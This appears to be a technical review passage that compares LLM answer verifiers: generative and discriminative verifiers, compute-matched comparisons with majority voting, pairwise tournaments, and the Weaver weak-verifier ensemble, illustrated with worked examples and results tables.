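All the generative verifiers in Lee and colleagues' comparison learned by imitating rationales. The researchers left out reinforcement learning because it would have introduced further differences between the verifiers. With reinforcement learning, a verifier writes its own checks and is rewarded when its verdict is right, so training requires a label for each solution but no rationale to copy.

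*Heimdall* (2025) applies this approach to competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled them by comparing final answers. The verifier sees only the summary at the end of each solution, without the long reasoning before it. This keeps the prompt short and removes many false starts, but it may remove evidence of where an error came from.

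The evaluation uses 60 questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2024 questions were also used to choose the best version of the verifier during training, so accuracy on them is likely to be somewhat too high. Only the 30 questions from 2025 are an independent test.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a more elaborate checking procedure. Their verifier goes through each solution twice, once forwards from the problem and once backwards from the conclusion. In each pass it plans a series of checks, carries them out, and gives a verdict. It can run Python code as it works. The final score is the average probability of "True" over the two passes.

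The verifier first learned to imitate 15,000 checks written by a language model, selected from those that reached the right verdict. It then trained with reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples. For each solution, it wrote eight checks and earned +1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each check by subtracting the group's average reward from the check's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight verdicts are right, the right ones score +0.58 each and the wrong ones −1.73. Training then makes the tokens in a check more probable if its score is positive and less probable if it is negative. If all eight verdicts are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the solution contributes nothing to this training.

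In the paper's best-known result, a verifier with only 4 billion parameters improved on a leading outcome reward model by 25.2 points. The results on MATH-500, with 128 solutions per problem, show the sources of this improvement.

| Verifier | Preparation for judging | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Scoring head, trained on preferences | 53.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scoring head, trained on preferences | 55.4 |
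| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step scores, trained on mathematics | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Prompt only | 72.4 |
| AgentV-RL, from Qwen3-4B | Two passes and training, no Python | 77.4 |
| AgentV-RL, from Qwen3-4B | Two passes and training, with Python | 79.0 |

The 25.2-point advantage is measured against Skywork, which is not the best outcome model in the table. Qwen3-4B with an ordinary prompt accounts for 18.6 of those points and adding Python for another 1.6, which leaves 5.0 for the two-pass procedure and the training together. The full procedure also generates more than three times as many tokens as the prompted model, so the two differ in computation too.

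The low scores of the two outcome models in the table do not show that scoring heads are weak. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also outputs only numbers, but it was trained on mathematics, and it beats the 70-billion-parameter model by almost 15 points. On GSM8K it also beats AgentV-RL, with 95.4% against 93.3%.

The contribution of reinforcement learning is uncertain. Zhang, Fu and colleagues report that the two-pass procedure without any training beat the prompted model by up to 2.6 points on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese university entrance questions. The full system leads by 5.5 points there with 128 solutions. They found that imitation improved on the untrained procedure and that reinforcement learning improved it further. However, they describe their comparison of model sizes as using no training, yet its six scores for the 4-billion-parameter model are identical to the trained model's scores in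 their main results, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

The benefit of training also depends on the starting model. With Llama-3.1-8B, which does not write long reasoning by default, AgentV-RL raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2% to 60.6%. This gain was more than twice that of Qwen3-4B, but Llama still scored well below what Qwen3-4B achieved with only a prompt. Among the other prompted models, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model reached 69.4%, while Mistral-Small-24B, which is larger but lacks that kind of reasoning training, reached 51.8%. Learning to solve problems at length seems to have prepared Qwen3-4B and the DeepSeek-R1 distilled model for verification better than specialised training prepared Llama.

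Zhang, Fu and colleagues also tested the verifier outside mathematics, measuring how often it judged a single solution correctly. On LiveCodeBench it was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Qwen3-4B. On 150 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, accuracy rose from 40% to 66%. The verifier could search the web for those questions, so access to the facts may have mattered as much as its training.

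## Which verifier selects better answers when its own computing cost is counted?

When compute is limited, it is usually best to generate more solutions and take a vote, preferably one that also uses a discriminative verifier's scores, which take little compute to produce. A generative verifier selects better answers once there is so much compute that further solutions hardly change the vote. Comparisons at a fixed number of solutions cannot show this, because they let a verifier that writes 32 rationales per solution use far more compute than one that outputs a single number.

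### The price of a verification

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared generative verification with self-consistency at equal inference budgets. They used the same model as generator and verifier, which makes the costs easy to add up. A language model with P parameters performs about 2P floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) for each token it writes. Suppose a solution takes T_S tokens and a verification takes T_V. Writing S solutions and verifying each one V times then costs

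2P · (S · T_S + S · V · T_V)

Let λ = T_V / T_S be the length of a verification relative to a solution. Dividing by 2P · T_S, the cost of one solution, gives

C = S(1 + λV)

C is therefore the total computation, measured in solutions. Voting has V = 0, so C = S. With λ = 2, generating four solutions and verifying each one 32 times gives C = 4 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 260. With the same computation, a system could generate 260 solutions and vote.

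At a fixed compute budget, a verifier that uses more compute also leaves fewer solutions to choose from, which limits what it can achieve. If the generator is right 30% of the time on a problem, four solutions include a correct one only 76% of the time. Among 260 solutions, a correct one is practically certain, and a vote will find it if the wrong answers are scattered. When the number of solutions is fixed, the selection gain and the selection shortfall add up to the same total for every verifier, but at a fixed budget the total depends on how many solutions the verifier leaves.

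Singhi and colleagues calculated λ from the token limits they set, not from measured lengths. Their fine-tuned verifiers could write up to 2,048 tokens and the generators up to 1,024, so λ = 2. If verifications were only as long as solutions, the compute in the example would be 132 instead of 260. Errors in λ could therefore change their compute ratios by a factor of about two, but not ten.

The formula leaves out the tokens the verifier reads and the compute used to train it. For the fine-tuned verifiers, GPT-4o wrote four rationales for each of four solutions to 7,500 problems, or 120,000 before filtering. This work is done only once, so it matters less the more often someone uses the verifier.

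### When generative verification overtakes voting

The generative verifier does better when methods are compared at a fixed number of solutions. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 verifications per solution matched self-consistency while using a quarter as many solutions. By the computation formula, however, each verified solution takes 65 times as much computation as an unverified one, so the verifier used about 16 times as much overall. Singhi and colleagues also tried fewer verifications per solution, and the generative verifier first matched self-consistency at 8 times the computation. It needed 128 times as much to gain 3.8% over the best self-consistency result.

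According to the abstract, generative verification needs "up to 8×" the computation to match voting, but the paper reports a larger figure elsewhere. The table shows how much more computation generative verification needed than voting.

| Generator and verifier | Test | Verifier | To match voting | To gain over voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
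| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16× | 256× | almost 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | Prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA-Diamond | Prompted | not given | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

In every row, voting is ahead at low budgets and the verifier is ahead at high ones. The sizes of the gains are much less certain, because the tests are small. The MATH sample has 128 problems, the GPQA sample has 64, and each AIME set has 30. If the gains are percentage points, 3.8% is about five MATH problems, and 2.5% on AIME 2025 is less than one problem.

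The factor of 128 can be misleading because voting on MATH stopped improving at around 128 solutions. The verifier's largest setting, 256 solutions with 32 verifications each, takes as much computation as generating 16,640 solutions, which is 130 times as much. Using all of that computation for voting would not have improved the results further, so the verifier is the better choice when that much is available. Voting is better when there is only enough computation for 50 solutions.

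Once the accuracy of voting levels off, a verifier can still improve relative to it by selecting the correct answer to problems where the most common answer is wrong.

The results by difficulty fit this explanation. Singhi and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest of MATH's five levels and found that the verifier helped more on the hardest, with a relative improvement of up to 30% over voting. But they divide the improvement by voting's success rate, which makes the same number of extra correct answers look larger on hard problems. A gain of six percentage points is a relative improvement of 30% if voting solves 20% of the problems, but only about 7% if it solves 90%. The near-doubling on AIME 2024 has the same problem, since doubling a low success rate may take only a few more correct answers on the 30 questions.

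Singhi and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than the same model prompted with two worked examples to reach the same accuracy on MATH, even though they counted each of its verifications as twice as long. Most settings needed at least 32 verifications per solution for good results, which suggests that single verifications are noisy. If training made each verification more reliable, fewer would be enough, and generative verification would overtake voting at a lower compute budget.

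The selection rule may also have raised the budget at which this happens. The generative verifier always picked the solution with the highest average score, so it didn't use how often each answer occurred.

### Dividing a budget between solutions and verifications

A system with a generative verifier can divide a fixed compute budget between solutions and verifications in many ways. With λ = 2, a budget of about 260 allows four solutions with 32 verifications each, 15 with eight each, or 52 with two each. The system may fail because it generates too few solutions to include a correct one or runs too few verifications to identify it.

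Singhi and colleagues measured how best to divide a compute budget between generating solutions and verifying them. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, they generated up to 128 solutions per problem and up to 128 verifications per solution, and calculated the accuracy of different combinations. They then found the best number of solutions S and of verifications per solution V at each budget C, and fitted one power law to S and another to V. The exponents show how fast S and V should grow with C.

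| Model on MATH | Exponent for solutions | Exponent for verifications | With ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.57 | 0.39 | 3.7 times the solutions, 2.5 times the verifications |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.32 | 5.6 times the solutions, 2.1 times the verifications |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.69 | 0.43 | 4.9 times the solutions, 2.7 times the verifications |

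The last column follows from the exponents. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 10^0.57 is 3.7. If the fits are sound, the two exponents should add up to about 1, because C is roughly λSV when most of the budget goes to verification. Their sums are 0.96, 1.07 and 1.12.

The paper's rule of thumb is that the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of verifications. This factor is the ratio of their exponents, which is 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6 for Llama-3.3-70B and 2.3 for Qwen. Because solutions should grow faster for all three models, a study that fixes the number of solutions and adds only verifications moves further from the best use of its budget.

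### Combining a verifier's scores with a vote

Montgomery and colleagues tested how much a discriminative verifier that takes little compute can improve voting. Their generator was the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, and their verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives their results for AIME 2025 with 32 solutions per problem.

| How the system picks an answer | Accuracy (%) | Gain over Pass@1 (points) |
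|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection (Pass@1) | 51.9 | – |
| Best-of-32 with the verifier | 60.8 | 8.9 |
| Self-consistency, no verifier | 66.6 | 14.7 |
| Weighted vote with the verifier | 68.8 | 16.9 |
| Pessimistic verification | 69.1 | 17.2 |

Best-of-32 and the two combined rules use the same verifier scores, yet the selection gain is 8.9 points with best-of-32 and 17.2 with one of the combined rules. The shortfall therefore also differs by 8.3 points. A plain vote gains 14.7 points without the verifier, so someone who saw only the best-of-32 result would conclude that the verifier is worse than voting, while someone who saw only the 17.2 points might credit the verifier with all of them.

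The weighted vote groups the solutions by their final answer and adds up the scores in each group. It returns the answer a with the largest total:

total(a) = sum of r(s) over all solutions s that end in a

This rule needs scores that are never negative, such as numbers between 0 and 1. Otherwise an additional vote could lower an answer's total.

Pessimistic verification uses the average score in each group and subtracts a penalty for small groups. If n_a of the N solutions end in answer a, the rule returns the answer with the largest value of

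average r(s) for a − α · ln N / (n_a + 1)

When α is 0, the rule uses only the average score. As α grows, the penalty dominates and the rule becomes an ordinary vote. Montgomery and colleagues set α to 0.5 after testing several values on separate problems.

An invented example with 32 solutions shows how the rules differ. Twenty-five of the solutions give one of the three answers that matter. The other seven each give a different answer and have low scores.

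| Answer | Votes | Average score | Total score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0.55 | 7.70 | 0.43 |
| B | 10 | 0.80 | 8.00 | 0.64 |
| C | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Self-consistency picks A, which has the most votes. Best-of-32 picks C because of one score, provided no other solution scores above 0.97. Both combined rules pick B, which has many votes and good scores. The penalty is 0.87 for an answer with one vote and 0.16 for an answer with ten, so pessimistic verification mostly protects against rare answers with a high score. Among answers with many votes, the average score determines its choice. If A had 20 votes and B had eight, with the same average scores, the weighted vote would switch to A and pessimistic verification would still pick B.

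This protection matters more as the number of solutions grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a very high score. On AIME 2024, best-of-N soon stopped improving and then got worse as Montgomery and colleagues added solutions. The combined rules kept improving, and at every size from 2 to 128 solutions they were 2.2 to 5.6 points ahead of voting. With four solutions, they raised accuracy from 66.8% to 79.7%, 3.7 points better than voting.

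On the four benchmarks tested with 32 solutions, pessimistic verification beat voting by 0.8 to 2.5 points. The 2.5-point lead on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one of the 30 questions. The paper gives a margin of ±0.5 points for these accuracies, but calculates it by redrawing solutions to the same questions, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty from having so few questions. The 2.1-point lead on GPQA is more informative about other subjects, because the verifier was trained only on mathematics.

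### The budget at which the order reverses

The discriminative verifier makes this improvement with little computation. Montgomery and colleagues estimated the computation for 32 solutions to an average AIME 2025 problem. Their generative verifier was Heimdall, which learned to check solutions through reinforcement learning.

| Step | Model size | FLOPs | Relative to writing the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
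| Writing 32 solutions | 32 billion | 2.0 × 10^16 | 1 |
| Scoring each one discriminatively | 1.5 billion | 4.1 × 10^14 | 0.02 |
| Verifying each one once with Heimdall | 32 billion | 3.1 × 10^16 | 1.55 |

By the cost formula, a solution takes 1.02 units of compute with a discriminative score and 1 + 1.55M with M generative verifications. With two verifications, that is 4.1 units, about four times as much as with a discriminative score, so at equal budgets the generative verifier chooses from about a quarter as many solutions. Both verifiers used pessimistic verification, so here the generative one also benefits from the votes.

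Heimdall did best with two verifications per solution. At that setting, the combined discriminative rules selected better answers up to 2.2 × 10^16 FLOPs, and Heimdall selected better answers above that. By the compute figures in the table, this budget is enough for about 34 solutions with discriminative scores, or between eight and nine that Heimdall verifies twice. At that point, Heimdall's more accurate verification makes up for having far fewer solutions. With one verification per solution, Heimdall did not overtake the discriminative rules in the range tested, which went up to 128 solutions.

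Montgomery and colleagues also measured time on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Writing 32 solutions took 1,434 seconds, scoring them took 1.66 seconds, and verifying each one twice took 3,424 seconds. Scoring adds 2% to the computation but only 0.1% to the time, because the processor can process a finished solution's tokens in parallel.

When cost is measured in time, the generative system was ahead at 22.5 minutes per problem. The paper's best-known figure, a 15.3-point lead for the discriminative system, comes from a limit of 13.8 minutes. According to the paper's timings, the generative system can write and verify about one or two solutions in that time, and with one there is nothing to select, while the discriminative system can write and score 16. At 15.7 minutes, enough for about four generatively verified solutions, the discriminative system's lead was 2.8 points.

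The 15.3-point difference therefore depends heavily on the time limit and on having one processor. The processor took 273 seconds to write one solution and 288 seconds to write four, but 783 seconds to write 16. With enough processors to write and verify every solution in parallel, the generative system could check many more solutions within 13.8 minutes. It would still have to wait for the verifications to finish, and it would use more computation in total.

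### Separating the verifier's size from its form

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of writing a rationale, because Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters as the discriminative verifier. Verifying a solution once with Heimdall takes nearly 76 times as much computation as scoring it with the discriminative verifier. If the computation for scoring grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a 32-billion-parameter discriminative verifier would need about 8.7 × 10^15 FLOPs to score the 32 solutions. Verifying each solution once with Heimdall would then take only about three and a half times as much computation. Scoring would also no longer be negligible, because it would add 44% to the computation used to write the solutions.

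A verifier's size also affects its accuracy. A larger discriminative verifier might score solutions better, and a smaller generative verifier would let the system check more solutions with the same compute. Either change would move the compute budget at which one verifier overtakes the other. The two verifiers were also trained differently, so the reversal at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOPs applies to these two verifiers, not to discriminative and generative verifiers in general.

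Lee and colleagues compare computing time more fairly, because they built all four verifier types from the same base model. The table gives each type's normalised time per solution on MMLU-Pro. The two generative types produced ten rationales for each solution.

| Verifier | Seconds per solution | Relative to a discriminative verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative outcome | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Discriminative process | 0.0005 | 1 |
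| Generative outcome | 0.0571 | 114 |
| Generative process | 0.0306 | 61 |

Per rationale, the generative outcome verifier took about 11 times as long as the discriminative one. The generative process verifier is faster than the outcome version because it stops at the first step it judges incorrect. Each of Heimdall's verifications took about 1,000 times as long as a discriminative score. Much of that larger ratio must come from Heimdall's size and its long reasoning about competition problems.

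On solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, the generative outcome verifier's best-of-16 accuracy was five points higher than the discriminative one's. Lee and colleagues did not test whether it would still be higher if both verifiers used the same amount of compute, which would let the discriminative verifier choose from more solutions. More solutions might not improve best-of-N much, but combining the scores with a vote might help, as it did on AIME.

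They recommend a discriminative verifier when computation or time is tight, and a generative outcome verifier when reliability matters more, especially in medicine and law. They also recommend generative verifiers when training data is scarce, because scarcity hurts discriminative ones more.

### Tasks without a common answer to vote on

Voting works only when a program can tell whether final answers match. Two software patches may both fix a fault without sharing a line of code, so a system cannot choose among patches by counting which one occurs most often. On such tasks, the choice is between different ways of using a verifier.

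Kwok and colleagues reduce the computation needed by getting more information from each verification. Their system, LLM-as-a-Verifier, is a generative verifier that compares solutions in pairs. A language model writes an analysis of two candidate solutions, then scores each on a 20-level scale. The levels are letters, so each is a single token. The system calculates the expected score from the probabilities of all 20 levels, whereas an ordinary judge would report only the level it writes. If the model gives level 15 a probability of 0.6 and level 16 a probability of 0.4, the score is 15.4.

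The system repeats this K times for each of C criteria, such as whether the solution meets every requirement and whether its logs show errors. The final score of a solution y to a task x is the average

R(x, y) = (1/CK) · sum over criteria, repetitions and levels of p(level) · value(level)

Reading the probabilities adds almost no computation because the model calculates them anyway. On pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt at Terminal-Bench tasks, a single expected score picked the correct attempt 74.7% of the time, about as often as averaging an ordinary judge's scores over 16 runs. The main advantage is that expected scores do not tie, while the ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons.

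On one task, which asked for a faster version of a database query, an ordinary judge with a five-level scale scored the correct attempt higher in 12 of 100 runs and tied the two attempts in the other 88. Expected scores on the same scale removed the ties but introduced errors: they were higher for the correct attempt in 69 runs and for the wrong one in 31. This was still better than breaking the judge's ties at random, which would give 56 correct choices on average. The 20-level scale gave 77.

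Some companies do not give users access to their models' token probabilities. To work around this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the analysis and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities were available. One run of this combination was right on 80.1% of the pairs, compared with 79.1% for GPT-5.5's own scores averaged over 16 runs. Gemini also received the solutions, so part of the improvement may come from having a second model look at them.

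The other large source of computation is the number of pairs, which is 190 for 20 candidates. The tournament in LLM-as-a-Verifier first arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each with its two neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, which helps to cancel any bias toward one position. The k candidates with the best results then serve as reference points, which the system compares with one another and with every other candidate. With 20 candidates and k = 5, the whole tournament takes at most 105 comparisons.

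Each comparison splits one win between two candidates. The system rescales their scores to lie between 0 and 1, then credits the first candidate with σ(R₁ − R₂) of the win and the second with the rest, where R₁ and R₂ are the rescaled scores and σ is the sigmoid function. Even the largest possible difference gives a candidate only 0.73 of a win, so one mistaken comparison cannot decide the tournament. The system selects the candidate with the highest average credit per comparison.

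Kwok and colleagues tested the tournament on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with 20 attempts each and compared it with the guided tournament that Singh and colleagues developed in *V1*.

| Method | Comparisons over the whole benchmark | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 0 | 52.6 |
| *V1*, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6 |
| *V1*, largest budget | 9,800 | 65.5 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, k = 1 | 2,570 | 65.8 |
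| LLM-as-a-Verifier, k = 9 | 9,630 | 67.1 |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4 |

The first 1,400 comparisons raise accuracy by 12 points, and using more than nine times as many adds less than three more. The two tournaments differ by even less. At about 9,700 comparisons, LLM-as-a-Verifier leads by 1.6 points, or between one and two tasks. For someone with a limited budget, making some comparisons therefore matters much more than which tournament they choose.

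The paper also compares three scoring methods on other benchmarks, each with a stated budget per problem. N is the number of candidates.

| Method | Budget | SWE-bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 23.5 | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| One solution at a time | N | 29.7 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| Pairs, with *V1* | 3N | 31.0 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| Pairs, with LLM-as-a-Verifier | 2N | 33.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 |

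LLM-as-a-Verifier matches or beats *V1* with two-thirds of *V1*'s budget. Its comparison with judging one solution at a time is less conclusive, because that method had only half as much budget, and Kwok and colleagues do not report how it performs with an equal budget of 2N. Judging solutions one at a time provides most of the gain on SWE-bench Lite and AIME, but only about half on HMMT.

These budgets count verifier comparisons, not FLOPs, so they cannot go directly into the cost formula. The computation per comparison also varies. In the main Terminal-Bench experiment, the system used three criteria and eight repetitions, so each pair took 24 written analyses. Five attempts form ten pairs, and comparing them all would take 240 analyses per task. The system gained 3.4 points over a single attempt by GPT-5.5. Whether this gain justifies the computation depends on how long the analyses are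 relative to the attempts, and on how much less computation per token the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, uses than the generator.

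## How much of the gap can an ensemble of weak verifiers close?

Weaver, an ensemble system built by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, closes about four-fifths of the distance between Pass@1 and Pass@100 when it uses 33 imperfect verifiers to choose among 100 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model. It closes less than half with an 8-billion-parameter generator and only small verifiers. Much of the improvement seems to come from having several good verifiers and knowing which are good. The formula that combines their votes adds less, and it assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently, but errors in panels of language models are often correlated.

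### What repeating a check cannot fix

A verifier's score can be off because of random error, which changes from run to run, or because of a bias that returns on every run. Some biases belong to one verifier, and others are common to many. If V verifiers score a solution M times each, and the three sources of error are unrelated, the variance of the error in the average score is

shared bias + own bias / V + random error / (V · M)

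Suppose the three terms are 1, 2 and 2, so a single score has an error variance of 5. Averaging sixteen runs of one verifier lowers the variance to 3.1, and averaging one run from each of sixteen verifiers lowers it to 1.25, but neither removes any of the shared bias.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared the two ways of adding scores, using solutions by Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives accuracy after selection, in percent.

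| Scores used | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward model, one score | 94.4 | 58.4 | 81.8 |
| Best reward model, five prompts | 93.2 | 55.3 | 82.5 |
| Five most accurate reward models | 95.4 | 64.1 | 87.3 |
| Best prompted judge, one verdict | 90.2 | 61.1 | 79.5 |
| Best prompted judge, five prompts | 88.1 | 57.2 | 80.8 |
| Five most accurate prompted judges | 93.4 | 65.2 | 85.4 |

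Going from one verifier to five raises the average by a little over four points for both reward models and judges. Scoring five times with the same verifier lowers it by 1.2 points for the reward model and 1.6 for the judge. The paper's text reports small average gains from repeated scoring, but its results include a gain only on MMLU-Pro. Reward models usually return the same score on every run, so repeated scoring required varying the prompt, and an unfamiliar prompt may have made some scores worse.

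### Keeping only what every check accepts

The simplest ensemble is an AND rule, which keeps a solution only if every check accepts it. Song and colleagues applied it to three ways a Qwen-2 model can judge its own answers: the probability it assigns to "Correct", a reasoned binary verdict and a reasoned grade. The selection gains are in percentage points.

| Model | Best single method | Best pair | All three |
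|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 3.39 | 3.12 | 3.11 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 5.27 | 7.68 | 7.61 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 4.66 | 5.24 | 5.46 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 2.51 | 3.35 | 3.65 |

The largest model gains 1.14 points over its best single method without any new model or training. By the odds rule, if two checks err independently, passing both multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by each check's ratio of true-positive to false-positive rate. An AND rule is also stricter than any of its parts, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the single methods with adjustable thresholds were already set to their best-performing values.

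The rule does not always help. Song and colleagues write that combining methods with non-trivial gaps improves verification, with the reasoned checks of the 0.5-billion-parameter model as the only exception they name. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain also falls slightly, from 5.27 to 5.08 points, when the binary verdict is added to the probability of "Correct", even though the binary verdict has a gain of 1.26 by itself. A check that is informative across all answers can still add no information about the answers that another check has accepted.

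An AND rule also allows any single verifier to reject a solution. If 33 verifiers each independently accept 90% of correct solutions, only 3% of correct solutions pass all 33. A larger ensemble needs a rule under which good verifiers can outweigh bad ones.

### Combining votes by Bayes' rule

Weaver turns every verifier's score into a vote to accept or reject, then calculates the probability that a solution is correct given all the votes. Let π be the share of solutions that are correct, and let t and u be each verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates. If the verifiers err independently, Bayes' rule gives

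P(correct | votes) = π · A / (π · A + (1 − π) · B)

A is the product of the votes' probabilities if the solution is correct, with a factor of t for each acceptance and 1 − t for each rejection. B is the same product if the solution is wrong, with u in place of t. Weaver returns the solution with the highest probability of being correct.

An invented example with π = 0.4 shows how the weights work.

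| Verifier | t | u | An acceptance multiplies the odds by | A rejection multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The odds that a solution is correct start at 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. If only Ann accepts it, the odds become 0.67 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, a probability of 0.44. If only Bob and Cat accept it, the odds become 0.67 × 0.14 × 1.75 × 1.2 = 0.2, a probability of 0.17. A plain average of the votes ranks these two solutions in the opposite order, scoring the first 1/3 and the second 2/3. Changing Ann's vote from reject to accept multiplies the odds by 21, while changing both of the other votes the same way multiplies them by only 5.25.

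### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With enough labelled solutions, anyone could measure t and u by counting. Weaver instead estimates them from how often the verifiers agree, a technique from weak supervision, a field that combines noisy sources of labels. For verifiers i and j, two kinds of equation connect the unknown rates to frequencies that need no labels:

P(i accepts) = π · t_i + (1 − π) · u_i

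P(i and j both accept) = π · t_i · t_j + (1 − π) · u_i · u_j

The second equation requires independent errors. Subtracting the product of the two acceptance rates from it leaves

P(both accept) − P(i accepts) · P(j accepts) = π(1 − π)(t_i − u_i)(t_j − u_j)

Two verifiers therefore agree more often than chance to the extent that both can tell correct solutions from wrong ones. In the example, Ann and Cat each accept 54% of all solutions, so we can't tell from their acceptance rates which is better. Bob accepts 52%. If their decisions were independent, Bob and either of the others would both accept 28.1% of solutions. In fact, Bob and Ann both accept 32.4%, and Bob and Cat both accept 28.8%. Ann's excess agreement with Bob is six times Cat's, the same ratio as between their true values of t − u, which are 0.6 for Ann and 0.1 for Cat.

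The excess agreements of all three pairs are enough to recover the rates. For Ann,

(t − u)² = (0.0432 × 0.0144) / (0.0072 × 0.24) = 0.36

so t − u is 0.6, and her acceptance rate of 54% then gives t = 0.9 and u = 0.3. The square root could also be −0.6, since three verifiers that are all worse than chance would agree in the same pattern. The method therefore has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance. With 33 verifiers there are 528 pairs, and no set of rates will fit all of them exactly. Weaver uses gradient descent to find the rates that minimise the squared differences between the two sides of the equations.

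Reward models give scores on different scales, so before combining verifiers, Weaver rescales each one's scores to lie between 0 and 1 and applies a threshold. If between 20% and 80% of solutions are correct, it then drops any verifier that accepts less than 20% or more than 80% of all solutions. On easier tasks it drops only verifiers that rarely accept, and on harder tasks only those that rarely reject.

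Turning scores into votes loses information. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a logistic regression to combine the verifiers, it did 2.9 to 6.4 points better with the original scores than with votes. But logistic regression needs far more labels than Weaver does.

### What the labelled sample contributes

Weaver assumes true labels for 1% of the problems, or about five to ten. It uses these labels to estimate π and to set the thresholds that turn scores into votes. The labels also affect which verifiers are kept, because the rule for dropping verifiers depends on π. There are too few labels to learn the weights directly. Logistic regression trained on 1% of the labels reached 70.5% on MATH-500 and 55.9% on GPQA Diamond, while Weaver reached 90.4% and 67.1% in a test with the same share of labels.

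Weaver may need more than 1% of the labels to reach its best results. In one table, average accuracy over four benchmarks is 79.0% with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 84.5% with 1% of the labels and 87.5% with 5%, after which more labels make no difference. The main result, 87.7%, is closer to the figure for 5%. On GPQA Diamond, the same table gives 67.1% with 1% of the labels, while the main result is 72.1%. However, another table reports an average of 87.5% with only 1%.

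Choosing which verifiers to drop matters about as much. Weaver averages 79.4% without dropping any and 85.2% after dropping those with extreme acceptance rates. Most of the increase comes from GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rises from 52.0% to 72.7%. In the same comparison, accuracy on MMLU-Pro is 85.0%, five points below the main result, while dropping only the verifiers that rarely accept gives 91.0%. The best setting therefore differs between benchmarks, and someone with a new task and ten labelled problems could easily choose a worse one.

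Saad-Falcon and colleagues also used some labelled information outside the 1%. Before building the ensemble, they excluded reward models that ranked solutions no better than chance on the benchmarks' training sets.

### How much of the shortfall Weaver closes

The August 2026 revision of the paper reports these accuracies with Llama 3.3 70B generating 100 solutions per problem. MMLU College contains the college-level questions from MMLU in six subjects.

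| Selection rule | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution (Pass@1) | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Perfect selection (Pass@100) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

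On average, Weaver has a selection gain of 19.3 points and falls 4.2 points short of Pass@100, while majority voting falls 19.7 points short. Weaver closes 92% of the distance to Pass@100 on the two MMLU benchmarks and about 75% on the other two. The paper's text gives three different figures for Weaver's lead over majority voting (12.3, 13.5 and 15.5 points), and the table supports 15.5.

The comparison with plain averaging is misleading because the plain average covers only the ten reward models that rank highest on RewardBench, while Weaver draws on 33 verifiers. When both methods combine the same verifiers, Weaver leads by 2.4 to 10.1 points, with the largest lead on GPQA Diamond. The curves that Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted to their results for different numbers of solutions also suggest a larger lead on GPQA Diamond than on MATH-500. At 100 solutions, they give 93% for Weaver and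 92% for plain averaging on MATH-500, so most of the gain there is available without weighting the verifiers. On GPQA Diamond, they give 67% for Weaver and 61% for plain averaging.

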